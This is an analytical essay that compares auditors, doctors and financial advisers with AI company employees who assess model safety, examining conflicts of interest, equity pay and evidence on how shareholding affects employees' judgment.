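# Paid professionals and AI company employees as judges of product safety: where the comparison holds and where it fails

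## What is being compared, and how payment bends judgment

Accountants, doctors and financial advisers give judgments that other people rely on, and many of them take money from someone who wants a particular judgment. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence now also ask some of their own employees to judge whether a model, the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot, is dangerous, and whether it is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release. That judgment is a *safety assessment*.

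An audit partner must decide whether to approve a client's accounts. The client has put a value on an asset that nobody trades, and the accounting rules leave room for argument. A researcher at an AI company faces a similar decision. The company has set in advance a level of dangerous ability, called a *capability threshold*, that triggers stronger safeguards, and the researcher must decide from mixed test results whether a new model has reached it. Both people know which answer would please the organisation that pays them, and neither can look up the right one. The partner's firm collects a fee from the client, while the researcher receives a salary from the AI company and often holds shares in it.

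Both have a *conflict of interest*, meaning that their own interest could pull against the judgment that others trust them to make. This does not imply that either has judged badly. One way they could do so is through *motivated reasoning*, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, usually without being aware of it. A researcher who hopes the model will stay under the threshold may accept a reassuring test at once but spend a week looking for the flaw in an alarming one. Looking for flaws is good practice, but this researcher has held the two results to different standards.

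*Expected bias* is the average error in favour of the payer or employer that one should predict before seeing a particular judgment. If J is the employee's judgment and D is the judgment that an equally informed person with nothing at stake would reach, expected bias is the average of J − D over many cases, counted as positive when it favours the employer. A single favourable assessment is therefore weak evidence of bias, since the model may really be safe. Averaging the opinions of ten colleagues from the same company cancels much of their individual error but does not remove any bias they share.

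Unconscious bias is only one route to an assessment that is too favourable, and the remedies differ by route.

| Route | What the employee believes | What the employee reports | What might correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious bias | The model is below the threshold | The same | A judge without the interest |
| Lying | The model has crossed it | That it has not | Penalties and a real chance of detection |
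| Knowing silence | The model has crossed it, or may have | Nothing, or only what a manager asked for | Safe ways to speak up |
| Selection | The model is below the threshold, in line with views that predate the job | The same | Judges who would never have joined, or who left |

*Selection* means a difference in views that comes from who joins and who leaves, without anyone changing their mind. At a single moment it is hard to distinguish from unconscious bias, because in both cases a sincere employee holds a convenient opinion. Tracking views over time can separate the two, since bias created by the job should appear after hiring and may fade after departure, while a selected view existed before the job and should outlast it.

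In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often do not realise how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. The theory focuses on these professionals rather than on the liars who usually draw public anger after a scandal.

### Auditors, doctors and advisers

A company usually proposes its own accounting treatment, and the auditor decides whether it complies with accepted accounting principles. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five short cases in which those principles offered no clear solution. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for a potential outside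 investor. Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

The gap of eight percentage points is modest, but it came from just a line in the instructions, with no real client and no fee. The participants also had reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form's title included the words "Auditor independence and bias". The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also varied whether people worked out their own answer before or after seeing the company's, and the order made no significant difference.

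That experiment cannot show whether the auditors believed what they wrote. Two further experiments in the same paper, with members of the public, give better evidence about belief. In each, 112 people worked in groups of four, as the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each side. After reporting publicly, the agents gave a private estimate that only the experimenter saw. They earned a bonus if it was close to the valuation of a panel of accounting and finance professors, which was $14 million. In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents were probably not lying, since biasing their private estimates could only lose them the bonus. They also underestimated their bias. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their estimates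 averaged $4.2 million below the panel's.

The same experiment varied the agents' pay. Some received a flat fee, some a share of the result and some a chance of future business, but the scheme made no significant difference to their private estimates. Moore and colleagues concluded that accountability to a partisan had swayed private beliefs more than money had. This result is awkward for anyone thinking about AI companies, because most suspicion of their employees begins with how much money they stand to make. It is also fragile, because the 56 agents were spread over three pay schemes and two sides, leaving about nine people in each combination, playing for a few dollars. An experiment of that size could easily miss a real effect of pay, and it provides little evidence about sums that change a person's life.

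With doctors the conflict is looser. Nobody hires a doctor to prescribe a particular brand, but drug companies do buy doctors lunch. In 2016 DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, matched federal records of industry payments to the prescriptions of 279,669 physicians under Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly serves older people. They looked at four promoted brand-name drugs, each of which competed with alternatives in its class. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Physicians who had received a single meal promoting the drug were more likely to choose it. For the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin the odds were 18% higher, and for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine they were more than double. (Desvenlafaxine made up only 0.6% of prescriptions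 in its class, so it stayed a rare choice even at doubled odds.)

DeJong and her co-authors state that they found an association, not a cause. Sales staff may well take lunches to doctors who already like the drug. The meals took place between August and December 2013, but the prescriptions covered the whole year, so some were written before the meal. Doctors who received more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed more of the drug. That fits influence, but it could also mean that the sales force spends most on its best prospects. The study is good evidence that small gifts are associated with favourable decisions across a whole profession. The auditors' experiment is better evidence of cause, because the researchers assigned the roles themselves, but its cases were invented.

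Greed may not fully explain why financial advisers recommend expensive funds, even though many take no direct payment from clients and live on commissions from the funds they sell. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018) compared advisers' own investments with their clients', using records from two Canadian firms for 1999 to 2013. The records covered 3,276 advisers with personal portfolios and almost 500,000 clients. The funds in the advisers' own portfolios charged an average of 2.43% a year, and those in their clients' portfolios 2.36%. Advisers chased past returns and traded often with their own money, just as they advised clients to do, and both groups trailed comparable benchmarks by about 3% a year after costs.

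The advisers kept the same habits after leaving the industry, when they had no clients left to persuade, and their trading showed no systematic change from before they entered it. This suggests they weren't buying bad funds just to persuade clients. In the version of the study published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2021, Linnainmaa and colleagues still concluded that these advisers mostly believed in what they sold. If so, banning commissions would improve their advice less than regulators hope.

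Payment can still matter when advice is sincere. Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that the conflict may lie with the firm, which responds to its own incentives by hiring people who will give sincere but expensive advice. They doubt that this happened in their sample, because the advisers were closer to franchisees than to employees and the firms did little screening beyond checking licences. AI companies choose their staff carefully, so the possibility is harder to rule out there. Linnainmaa and colleagues also cite research on American estate agents, who left their own homes on the market for longer than their clients' homes and sold them for more, so they evidently knew better than they advised. A profession can therefore serve its own interest through sincere error or knowing self-dealing, and one has to check which.

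### What AI companies ask their staff to judge

Two of the leading developers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), publish the rules they use to assess their own models. Much of the assessment concerns thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The next level, "Critical", covers unprecedented dangers and calls for safeguards even during development. Testers can measure how much better novices do with the model than without it, but someone still has to decide whether the improvement is meaningful.

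Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) sets a threshold for the automation of research, which a model crosses if it could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost. The company will also count the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation plausibly explains much of the change. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say very specifically in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Staff opinion can fill the gap, and in one case sixteen employees answered a survey on whether their company's new model had crossed a threshold. This looks much like the auditors' cases, in which there is a written rule and a set of facts but no unambiguous way to apply the rule to the facts.

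Once a model has crossed a threshold, the company must consider safeguards. OpenAI requires protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic has moved towards asking for a strong argument that the risk is low. It admits that this flexibility has a drawback, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

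Someone then writes up the results. A *system card*, published when a model is released, sets out the company's safety assessment of that model. Anthropic also publishes a *risk report* every three to six months, which covers its models together and explains whether it thinks their benefits justify their risks. The drafters decide how prominently to place a worrying result and how heavily to qualify it, and the company decides what to redact. An employee can bias these documents even if every number in them is correct. The last step is deciding whether to release the model, or to continue training it or using it internally.

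At Anthropic, internal subject experts assess the risks and draft the report, and the company gathers feedback from other staff. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision. They share it afterwards with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that has a say in choosing directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway. An outside review is required if the Trust asks for one, or if the report omits important information about a model that has passed the research-automation threshold. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes that threshold as "a very high bar".

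At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that the committee can delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved. William Saunders resigned after three years on OpenAI's safety research teams and explained why in an essay, *Principles for the AGI Race*. He objected that under the original framework the chief executive remained the main decision-maker and could override the advisory group. Saunders left in open disagreement with the leadership, so his account is not neutral, but the published rules still support him on this point, since they let the leadership reject the group's advice.

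These arrangements are changing. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, after a model called Astra had come close to the Critical level for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). There is also a dispute over who does the assessing. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

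This division of labour probably makes an AI researcher's *decisiveness*, the chance that one person's judgment changes what the organisation does, much lower than an audit partner's. A client cannot ignore a partner who declines to approve its accounts, but when a researcher concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, more senior people may accept or overrule that conclusion. The executives at the end of the process have far more decisiveness, and they also answer for the company's commercial results.

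### Carrying a finding from one group to another

AI company employees differ from auditors in several ways that could matter. They hold shares in the company, whereas an auditor's firm earns a fee. Many of them believe in the company's mission. They have technical knowledge of the product and argue openly about its dangers, and a bad enough mistake could kill them along with everyone else. They also judge safety largely without the licensing requirements and legal liability that auditors face.

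To judge whether any of these makes the whole comparison fail, or makes the problem far worse, we need to know which way it shifts judgment, by how much, and what would correct the error. The experiment with auditors gives partial answers. Working for the company pushed them towards approval, by about eight points in those five cases. Forming their own view first did not noticeably help, and in the later experiments a bonus for accuracy did not remove the lean. The direction is just as clear for the Canadian advisers, but to correct their error they would need to change their minds about how markets work.

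A single difference between the two groups may improve judgment in one way and worsen it in another. Expertise, for example, might make an AI researcher better at spotting a dangerous result and also better at explaining it away. If so, its overall effect is uncertain, and evidence that AI researchers are clever would not settle it.

The comparison between auditors and AI company researchers is only as good as the causes of bias they share. Being paid is a surface similarity. If auditors favour a client because they fear losing it, the finding has little bearing on a salaried researcher, who has no client to lose. If they do so because they feel answerable to someone whose preferences they know, it applies rather well, since the researcher has a manager, who may have a launch date to meet. The experiments support the second explanation, as far as experiments of their size can. Shared causes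 would let us predict only the direction of the bias, not its size. The eight points come from five accounting puzzles, and nobody should expect the same number in a judgment about biological weapons.

The audit partner may be the wrong comparison in one respect, because she did not prepare the accounts, whereas the AI researcher often helped to build the model or make it safe. Saunders argues that people who have put a lot of time and energy into something cannot be trusted to think critically about its possible dangers, and he wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in every high-risk decision. The bargaining experiments contain a rough parallel. In the last one, Moore and colleagues also asked for private, impartial valuations from the buyers and sellers themselves, whose pay depended on the price. Sellers said about $18 million and buyers about $11 million, a gap of roughly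 $7 million, compared with some $5 million between the agents, who were paid a flat fee. They did not test whether the difference between the two gaps was more than chance, but it is at least a reason to ask whether an AI employee is more like the auditor or the seller.

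## How an equity stake differs from a fee

The sellers in the bargaining experiment wanted a high price because they kept the proceeds. Many AI company employees have a similar incentive because part of their pay is an *equity stake*, meaning shares in their employer or rights to shares. An audit firm paid a fee for a piece of work can collect the same amount whether its client's value doubles or halves. An employee's stake rises and falls with the company's value, which the staff's own conclusions about its models can affect.

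### How AI companies pay their staff

Employees receive a cash salary and usually a grant of equity as well. The grant may be options, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price, or restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. Either kind becomes the employee's own only over time, on a schedule called *vesting*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its finance chief, Krishna Rao, options on 14 million shares at $1.30 each when it hired him in 2024. A quarter vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three years. His salary in 2025 was $706,250. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share, and at that price the whole grant would be worth more than $1.1 billion before tax. Few employees have grants nearly that large, but smaller ones work the same way.

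Most of Anthropic's stock units vest over four years. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026), vesting also required the company to go public. Until then, an employee could complete years of the schedule and still own none of those shares.

Before a company goes public, employees can sell their shares only in occasional offers to investors. Anthropic completed one in April 2026 at $25.91 a share. TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that investors wanted more shares than employees would sell. By November, the price had more than tripled. The employees' reluctance to sell suggests that they expected a rise, though some may just have wanted to delay paying tax.

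The listing made it easier for staff to sell their shares, within limits. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes results early in 2027. After that, most must commit in advance to the number of shares, price and date of any sale, often 60 days ahead.

Anthropic has not disclosed how much equity a typical employee holds. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) cites the company's filing, which valued all outstanding options at $98.2 billion at the end of June, after subtracting what holders must pay to use them. About half had vested. The total averages roughly $18.5 million for each of the 5,300 people who worked there in September, but that average is misleading. The options had an average purchase price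 of $2.89, and the shares had already reached $17.66 at the end of 2025, so most of the options probably date from before the price rose sharply. At least four-fifths of the staff joined after 2024, and a researcher who arrived in 2026 may have a colleague whose stake is fifty times larger.

Equity also makes up most of the companies' staff costs. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) reports that it accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's personnel costs in the latest quarter. The proportion was almost the same at OpenAI's British subsidiary in 2025. Its 110 employees shared £87 million in pay and £168 million in share-based pay, according to company accounts that Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (2026) cites from the *Guardian*. These are accounting costs, so they do not show how much money employees had available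 to spend.

OpenAI is still private, and much of what outsiders know about its shares comes from journalists. 李, in *IPO前再套现*, cites CNBC for a large sale of staff shares in August. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) covers a funding round in November and found no company statement confirming it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said he thinks the company will be ready for a stock market listing in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, which cites Reuters.

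| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Latest valuation | About $1.5 trillion at the November 2026 listing price (press estimate) | $852 billion in March 2026 (company statement); $1.25 trillion in November (press reports, unconfirmed) |
| Latest sale of staff shares | $4.66 billion in April 2026, including some other holders (company filing) | About $7 billion in August 2026 (press reports) |
| Cost of share-based pay | $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026 (company filing) | £168 million in 2025, British subsidiary only (company accounts) |
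| Stock market | Listed in November 2026 | No listing in 2026 (chief executive); probably ready in 2027 (president) |

### Three claims behind the suspicion

The argument that equity biases safety assessments needs three claims to be true:

1. An unfavourable finding lowers the company's value.
2. The employee who makes the finding owns enough of the company to care.
3. Her finding affects what happens.

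**Does an unfavourable finding lower the company's value?** A client wants its auditor to approve the accounts, and a refusal is only bad news for the client. In an AI model, however, a dangerous ability is often also a valuable one. The research-automation threshold is the clearest case, because many investors hope for a model that could replace the company's research staff. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the registration statement that Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public. He takes the company's core plan to be AI that improves AI, and notes its claim that it will lose to rivals without it. A researcher who concludes that a model has crossed the threshold is therefore also reporting that the plan is working. The same conclusion may delay the model or require expensive safeguards. She has financial reasons both to reach that conclusion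 and to avoid it, and which are stronger will vary from case to case.

The inference that AI companies profit from frightening people is too cynical. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such a filing, so its length is poor evidence that frightening people helps sell shares. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. If he's right, Anthropic expected investors to like its AI's abilities and dislike the danger. That is one reader's judgment, but it fits the incentives that an equity stake should create to play up ability and play down danger.

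Valuations don't show how a safety finding affects the value of an equity stake either. OpenAI's Astra came close to the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks in August, and by November investors were reportedly valuing OpenAI at 47% more than in March. They also reportedly paid less than OpenAI had first sought. Too much else happened in those months to attribute the increase or the shortfall to a safety finding.

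Finding that a model is powerful can raise the value of a researcher's equity. Finding that its safeguards don't work, or that it disobeys instructions, reveals a defect and is unlikely to make the company worth more. If equity biases judgment, then, it should do so more when staff decide whether safeguards are good enough than when they decide whether a model is powerful. If this prediction is right, a company's readiness to announce dangerous abilities is probably little evidence that it judges its safeguards honestly.

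Shareholders do have one reason to want careful assessments. Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident involving any leading AI system could bring public backlash and regulation that would hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An employee who expects a release to go badly could therefore protect the value of her shares by stopping it. But a careless rival could cause the same backlash however cautious she is, which weakens this incentive.

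The timing of a stock market listing can matter more than the company's long-run value. While Anthropic's stock units still depended on the listing, a finding serious enough to postpone it would have delayed them all. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, saying that safety work had to progress further first. If that is the real reason, OpenAI's staff will be able to sell on the open market sooner the sooner that work looks finished. A researcher in that position has a financial reason to reach a reassuring conclusion, even if an alarming one would impress investors.

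Judging by the sums involved, many employees probably own enough equity to care about its value, but a rich employee may care less about the next million. In a comment on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, an OpenAI employee guesses that quite a few colleagues, especially senior ones, no longer work for financial gain. The commenter suggests that they want to achieve something in the field, enjoy writing code, or like being part of something important, and that the people who care most about money leave after a few years to retire or start their own companies.

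The guess is plausible, and it comes from someone who can observe the people concerned. But it is one insider's impression of what motivates colleagues, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that people know even their own motives. It is also weak evidence about newer staff, who may have a mortgage and no vested shares. Anthropic's founders have made a non-binding pledge to give away 80% of their equity. Such a pledge reduces what a founder would personally lose if the share price fell, but the causes she supports would lose the rest, and she may care more about those causes than about her personal wealth.

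The rules on selling make the stake harder to ignore. Anthropic's advance-commitment rule is meant to reduce insider trading, and it should stop an employee from selling her shares right after she sees an alarming test result. But it also means she must bear any fall in the price that her own finding causes. If she has already scheduled a sale, she has a reason to prefer that the bad news come out after it.

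**Does her finding affect what happens?** This depends on her decisiveness, which for most researchers is low. To see how much this matters, suppose that a researcher holds $3 million of equity, that an unfavourable finding would lead to a delay that cuts its value by 5%, and that her view decides the matter one time in twenty. All these figures are assumed. Her expected loss is

$3,000,000 × 0.05 × 1/20 = $7,500.

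Now take an audit partner, whose figures are also assumed. She alone signs the opinion, and refusing would carry a 40% chance of losing a client worth $120,000 a year to her. Her expected loss is

$120,000 × 0.40 = $48,000.

The partner has more than six times as much to lose as the researcher, counting only one year of the client's business. The researcher may also recover her loss when the model is released. On these assumptions, an ordinary researcher with a seven-figure stake is under less financial pressure than an ordinary auditor.

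The financial pressure is greatest on the senior staff who can overrule everyone else. If the researcher's stake were $19.2 million and everything else stayed the same, the researcher would stand to lose as much as the partner. That stake is close to the simple average of Anthropic's options in June. An executive who makes the final decision and holds $300 million would lose $15 million from the same 5% fall. Such a holding is realistic for a founder. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that each of the seven founders planned to sell nearly 3.4 million shares in the listing alone, worth about $280 million at the final price.

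### Why the sums may not predict the bias

The researcher expects to lose $7,500 by *saying* that the model is dangerous, but she also has a reason to hope that it isn't. If the model has crossed the threshold, and her colleagues will find this out whatever she writes, she stands to lose the full $150,000. Her low decisiveness does not reduce that sum. The audit partner's loss depends on her own refusal, which gives her a motive to reach a particular verdict. The researcher's motive is closer to what motivated reasoning means, because it is a motive to believe a particular fact. Measured by what she has reason to hope for, she has about three times as much at stake as the partner, which reverses the ranking.

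Either ranking could mislead if bias does not grow in proportion to money. If the cheap lunches that DeJong and colleagues studied did influence doctors, the effect was far larger than one would expect from the price of a meal. The amount may still matter somewhat, since doctors who received more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed more of the drug.

Suppose bias works like a switch that any friendly relationship or modest interest can turn on. It would then be on for both the partner and the researcher, and we could learn almost nothing about whose judgment is more biased from the gap between $7,500 and $48,000. The valuation experiments fit this view, since the agents leaned towards their own side under every pay scheme, although the groups were small. If bias does work this way, halving a researcher's stake would achieve little, but removing it might help, which is the reasoning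 behind proposals to pay evaluators in cash. If bias instead rises steadily with money, companies should worry most about their early employees and executives. Studies of lunches can't show which view is right for sums in the millions.

### Does the threat of disaster make shareholders careful?

Equity might still encourage caution, because a disaster caused by the company's model would destroy the value of its shares. But shares cannot fall below zero, so the holder's losses stop there, however much harm the disaster does to everyone else.

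Let V be the company's value, and suppose that releasing a model brings a 99% chance of a 5% gain and a 1% chance of ruin. The shareholders together can expect

0.99 × 0.05V − 0.01 × V = 0.0395V,

a gain of 3.95%. Suppose that ruin would also cost other people 100V. Society as a whole can then expect

0.0395V − 0.01 × 100V = −0.9605V,

a loss of almost the company's entire value. These figures are assumed too, but a cost of 100V is not absurd for a catastrophe. At Anthropic's listing value it would be $150 trillion, somewhat more than the world produces in a year.

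With the same gain and the same losses, shareholders should favour release if the chance of ruin is below about 1 in 21, while society should favour it only below about 1 in 2,000. Equity does reward some caution, since no sensible shareholder would accept a one-in-ten chance of ruin for a 5% gain. But between the two limits, release benefits shareholders at the expense of society as a whole, and a shareholder who estimated the danger perfectly would still want to go ahead.

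The calculation leaves out the benefits to customers and the public, which would narrow the gap. In the 1% case, the release would break even if those benefits were worth about 0.97V, or nearly $1.5 trillion at Anthropic's size. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases may easily believe that a powerful model could bring benefits that large, but that is a lot to expect from a single release that the company could instead delay by three months.

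Insurance could in principle make the company bear some of the losses that fall on outsiders. An insurer that had to pay the victims would charge more to cover a dangerous model, and the higher premium would lower the value of the shares before anything went wrong. But Anthropic has warned investors that the damage from a catastrophic incident could be too large for it to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The share price is therefore least likely to reflect catastrophic losses, which matter most here.

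*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* extends this reasoning to an extreme case. For a company that cares only about its finances, bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad, because it is worth nothing after either. In the essay's example, a company has two options. Option A carries a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing. Option B is a certain loss of 20% of the company's market share. A company that followed its financial interests would choose Option A, even though nobody gains from it and almost every employee would prefer Option B.

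Employees do not value their lives at zero, and their own exposure to a catastrophe changes the calculation for them. The essay accepts this but describes ways the company could still choose Option A, such as large payments and selective hiring. If the true risk is 10% but people's estimates vary, a company can hire people who sincerely believe the risk is acceptably small. It could also replace those who object, or divide its teams so that nobody has all the facts needed to see the danger. These practices don't require malice, since companies may adopt them simply because they help them compete.

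The essay presents these mechanisms as possibilities and does not settle how much each one matters. An OpenAI employee who commented on it calls selective hiring "very real", because many people who fear a catastrophe refuse to join the company and others leave under the strain. The employee doubts that divided teams explain much, and says that people don't really get fired for caring about the danger, apart from one complicated case. The best insider evidence in the discussion therefore supports selection more than pressure, but it covers only one company.

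Equity probably adds to the selection of optimistic employees. An offer that is two-thirds shares is worth more to an applicant who thinks the company will flourish than to one who expects a disaster or a government ban, so the pessimist may take a job elsewhere. In that case the stake would affect the company's safety assessments without changing any employee's mind, and taking away employees' shares after they joined would not undo the effect.

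### When employees act together

An individual researcher may have little influence, but the staff as a whole can have a great deal. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, builds on work by the professors Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to abandon social commitments under market pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by shielding their boards from shareholders, but the chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Both companies gave large stakes in future profits to employees and technology suppliers, whom they cannot easily replace. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit as shareholders do and can also cripple the company by leaving.

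Its main case is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Altman, and many employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within days he was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Staff had a lot of money at stake. Investors were backing away from a planned purchase of employee shares, and some were considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. The sale went through in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Fear of unemployment does not explain the revolt well, since other companies were eager to hire these employees.

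Loyalty to Altman, anger at a board that had explained little, or a belief that the company would do more good under him would explain the employees' actions against the board as well as their shares would. The chapter presents its account of what happened as speculation. The employees also weren't judging a model's safety. The case shows that staff can defeat their own board by acting together, but it doesn't show that their shares motivated them.

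Hart and Zingales also argue that small shareholders can feel little responsibility for how a sale turns out, which complicates the third claim. If an investor gets a generous offer for her shares from a buyer who would run the company irresponsibly, her few votes will almost certainly not decide the sale, so she feels little responsibility for the result and takes the money. Similarly, a researcher who decides the matter one time in twenty faces a smaller financial penalty for an honest finding, but may also feel less responsible for a dishonest one, so we should not assume that people with little influence judge more honestly.

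Anthropic has since separated some votes from money. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust as "financially disinterested trustees," and the Trust has the power to elect most of the board. Employees receive a special class of shares that carries votes on a few matters but no claim on profits, though many also own ordinary shares or options. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, which would give the final decision to people with a large financial stake in the outcome.

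The law review chapter considers tying equity to safety instead. Employees would receive more shares if the company met its safety goals and avoided accidents, and fewer if it did not. The chapter identifies two obstacles. First, safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it would have great influence over everyone's pay. Second, shares that vest in three years do little to discourage a mistake discovered after ten, and few recruits would agree to wait much longer. The scheme would also pay the people who write safety assessments more for concluding that the goals had been met. The chapter suggests leaving the measurement to an external referee such as Anthropic's Trust. That would remove the conflict only if the referee could find out what the models can do without depending on reports from the employees whose pay it was setting.

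## What is known about shareholding employees' judgment

An equity stake gives employees reasons to hope for certain conclusions, but people do not always believe what they hope is true. Two studies come closest to measuring how owning shares affects ordinary employees, though neither looks at safety assessments. One covers Google between 2004 and 2008, and the other covers American firms whose shareholders sued them for misreporting their finances.

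### Share prices and mood

In *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz tested whether Google staff thought and behaved differently on days when the company's share price rose. Daily price movements are hard to predict, so they were unlikely to coincide with anything employees had already planned. The data included about 4,900 responses to a job satisfaction survey, some 270,000 job interviews, and more than 10,000 ideas that employees had posted on an internal board for colleagues to rate. They also included trades from an internal market where staff bet on whether Google would meet its own goals, such as deadlines.

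When the share price rose by 2%, roughly one standard deviation of its daily movement, the price of bets on success rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. Staff who had priced a deadline as 60% likely to be met would then price it at 63% or 64%. This is the most relevant result for AI companies, because it concerns what employees believe about their employer. But on days when the share price rose, employees also gave lower scores to colleagues' ideas and to job applicants. An engineering applicant's chance of passing an interview round fell by about 0.8 percentage points, compared with a pass rate of roughly 35% across all rounds. The effects wore off within a day or two.

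| Outcome | Change when the share price rose by one standard deviation | Larger for employees with more shares? |
|---|---|---|
| Bets that Google would meet its goals | 3 to 4 percentage points more optimistic | No comparison reported |
| Job satisfaction | 0.01 standard deviations higher at average holdings | Yes |
| Scores in engineering interviews | Slightly lower | Yes |
| Scores in other interviews | Slightly lower | No, if anything smaller |
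| Ratings of colleagues' ideas | About 0.04 standard deviations lower | No significant difference |
| Working time | About two and a half minutes shorter | No significant difference |

The size of an employee's holding mattered most clearly for satisfaction. On good days, satisfaction rose much more than average among employees with large grants of shares and options, but fell among the fifth of staff with the smallest grants. Cowgill and Zitzewitz don't report a comparison by size of holding for the bets, so their paper is not evidence that employees with more shares are more optimistic about their employer.

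Even where the reaction grew with holdings, the shares may not have caused it, because Google did not hand them out at random and may have given more to excitable people. Cowgill and Zitzewitz checked this in two ways. Employees with large holdings reacted more strongly to Google's own share price, but not to the stock market as a whole. In a personality test of about 3,300 employees, those with larger grants were, if anything, slightly more emotionally stable. Both checks make it more likely that the shares were the cause, though the researchers accept that only something close to random assignment would settle the question.

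They think mood best explains the overall pattern. If good news had improved Google's prospects, it would have been a reason to hire more people and back more ideas, and its effect on employees would not have disappeared two days later. Mood is not quite the same as motivated reasoning, since a cheerful employee need not want any particular answer. The results are also a reason not to assume that optimism about a company makes people lenient about its work. An AI researcher whose shares have just risen might become too confident that a release will go well and yet judge the safeguards she is reviewing slightly more harshly.

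Comparing good days with bad ones also can't detect a constant bias. If owning shares made an employee favour the company equally on both, the bias would cancel out. In the paper's one result about constant differences, employees with more shares gave colleagues' ideas lower ratings whether the share price rose or fell, contrary to the usual suspicion that shareholders favour their company. But they also tended to have joined Google earlier, and longer experience may have made them stricter. Anyone who compares AI company staff by the size of their holdings will face the same difficulty.

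### Options and silence

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined stock options granted below executive level. It covered 784 cases at 663 American firms that faced shareholder lawsuits between 1996 and 2011. According to Human Resources Online's *Shares in return for silence*, these firms granted staff options over an average of 2.49% of their outstanding shares while they were misreporting. Firms that had not misreported granted 1.62%. The misreporting firms had increased their grants by 0.32 percentage points, and cut them to 1.67% after the misreporting came to light.

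Among firms that committed fraud, those that no insider reported had granted 78% more stock options than those that whistleblowers exposed (Morris, 2017, *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud*). Call and colleagues conclude that firms discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a financial reason to keep quiet.

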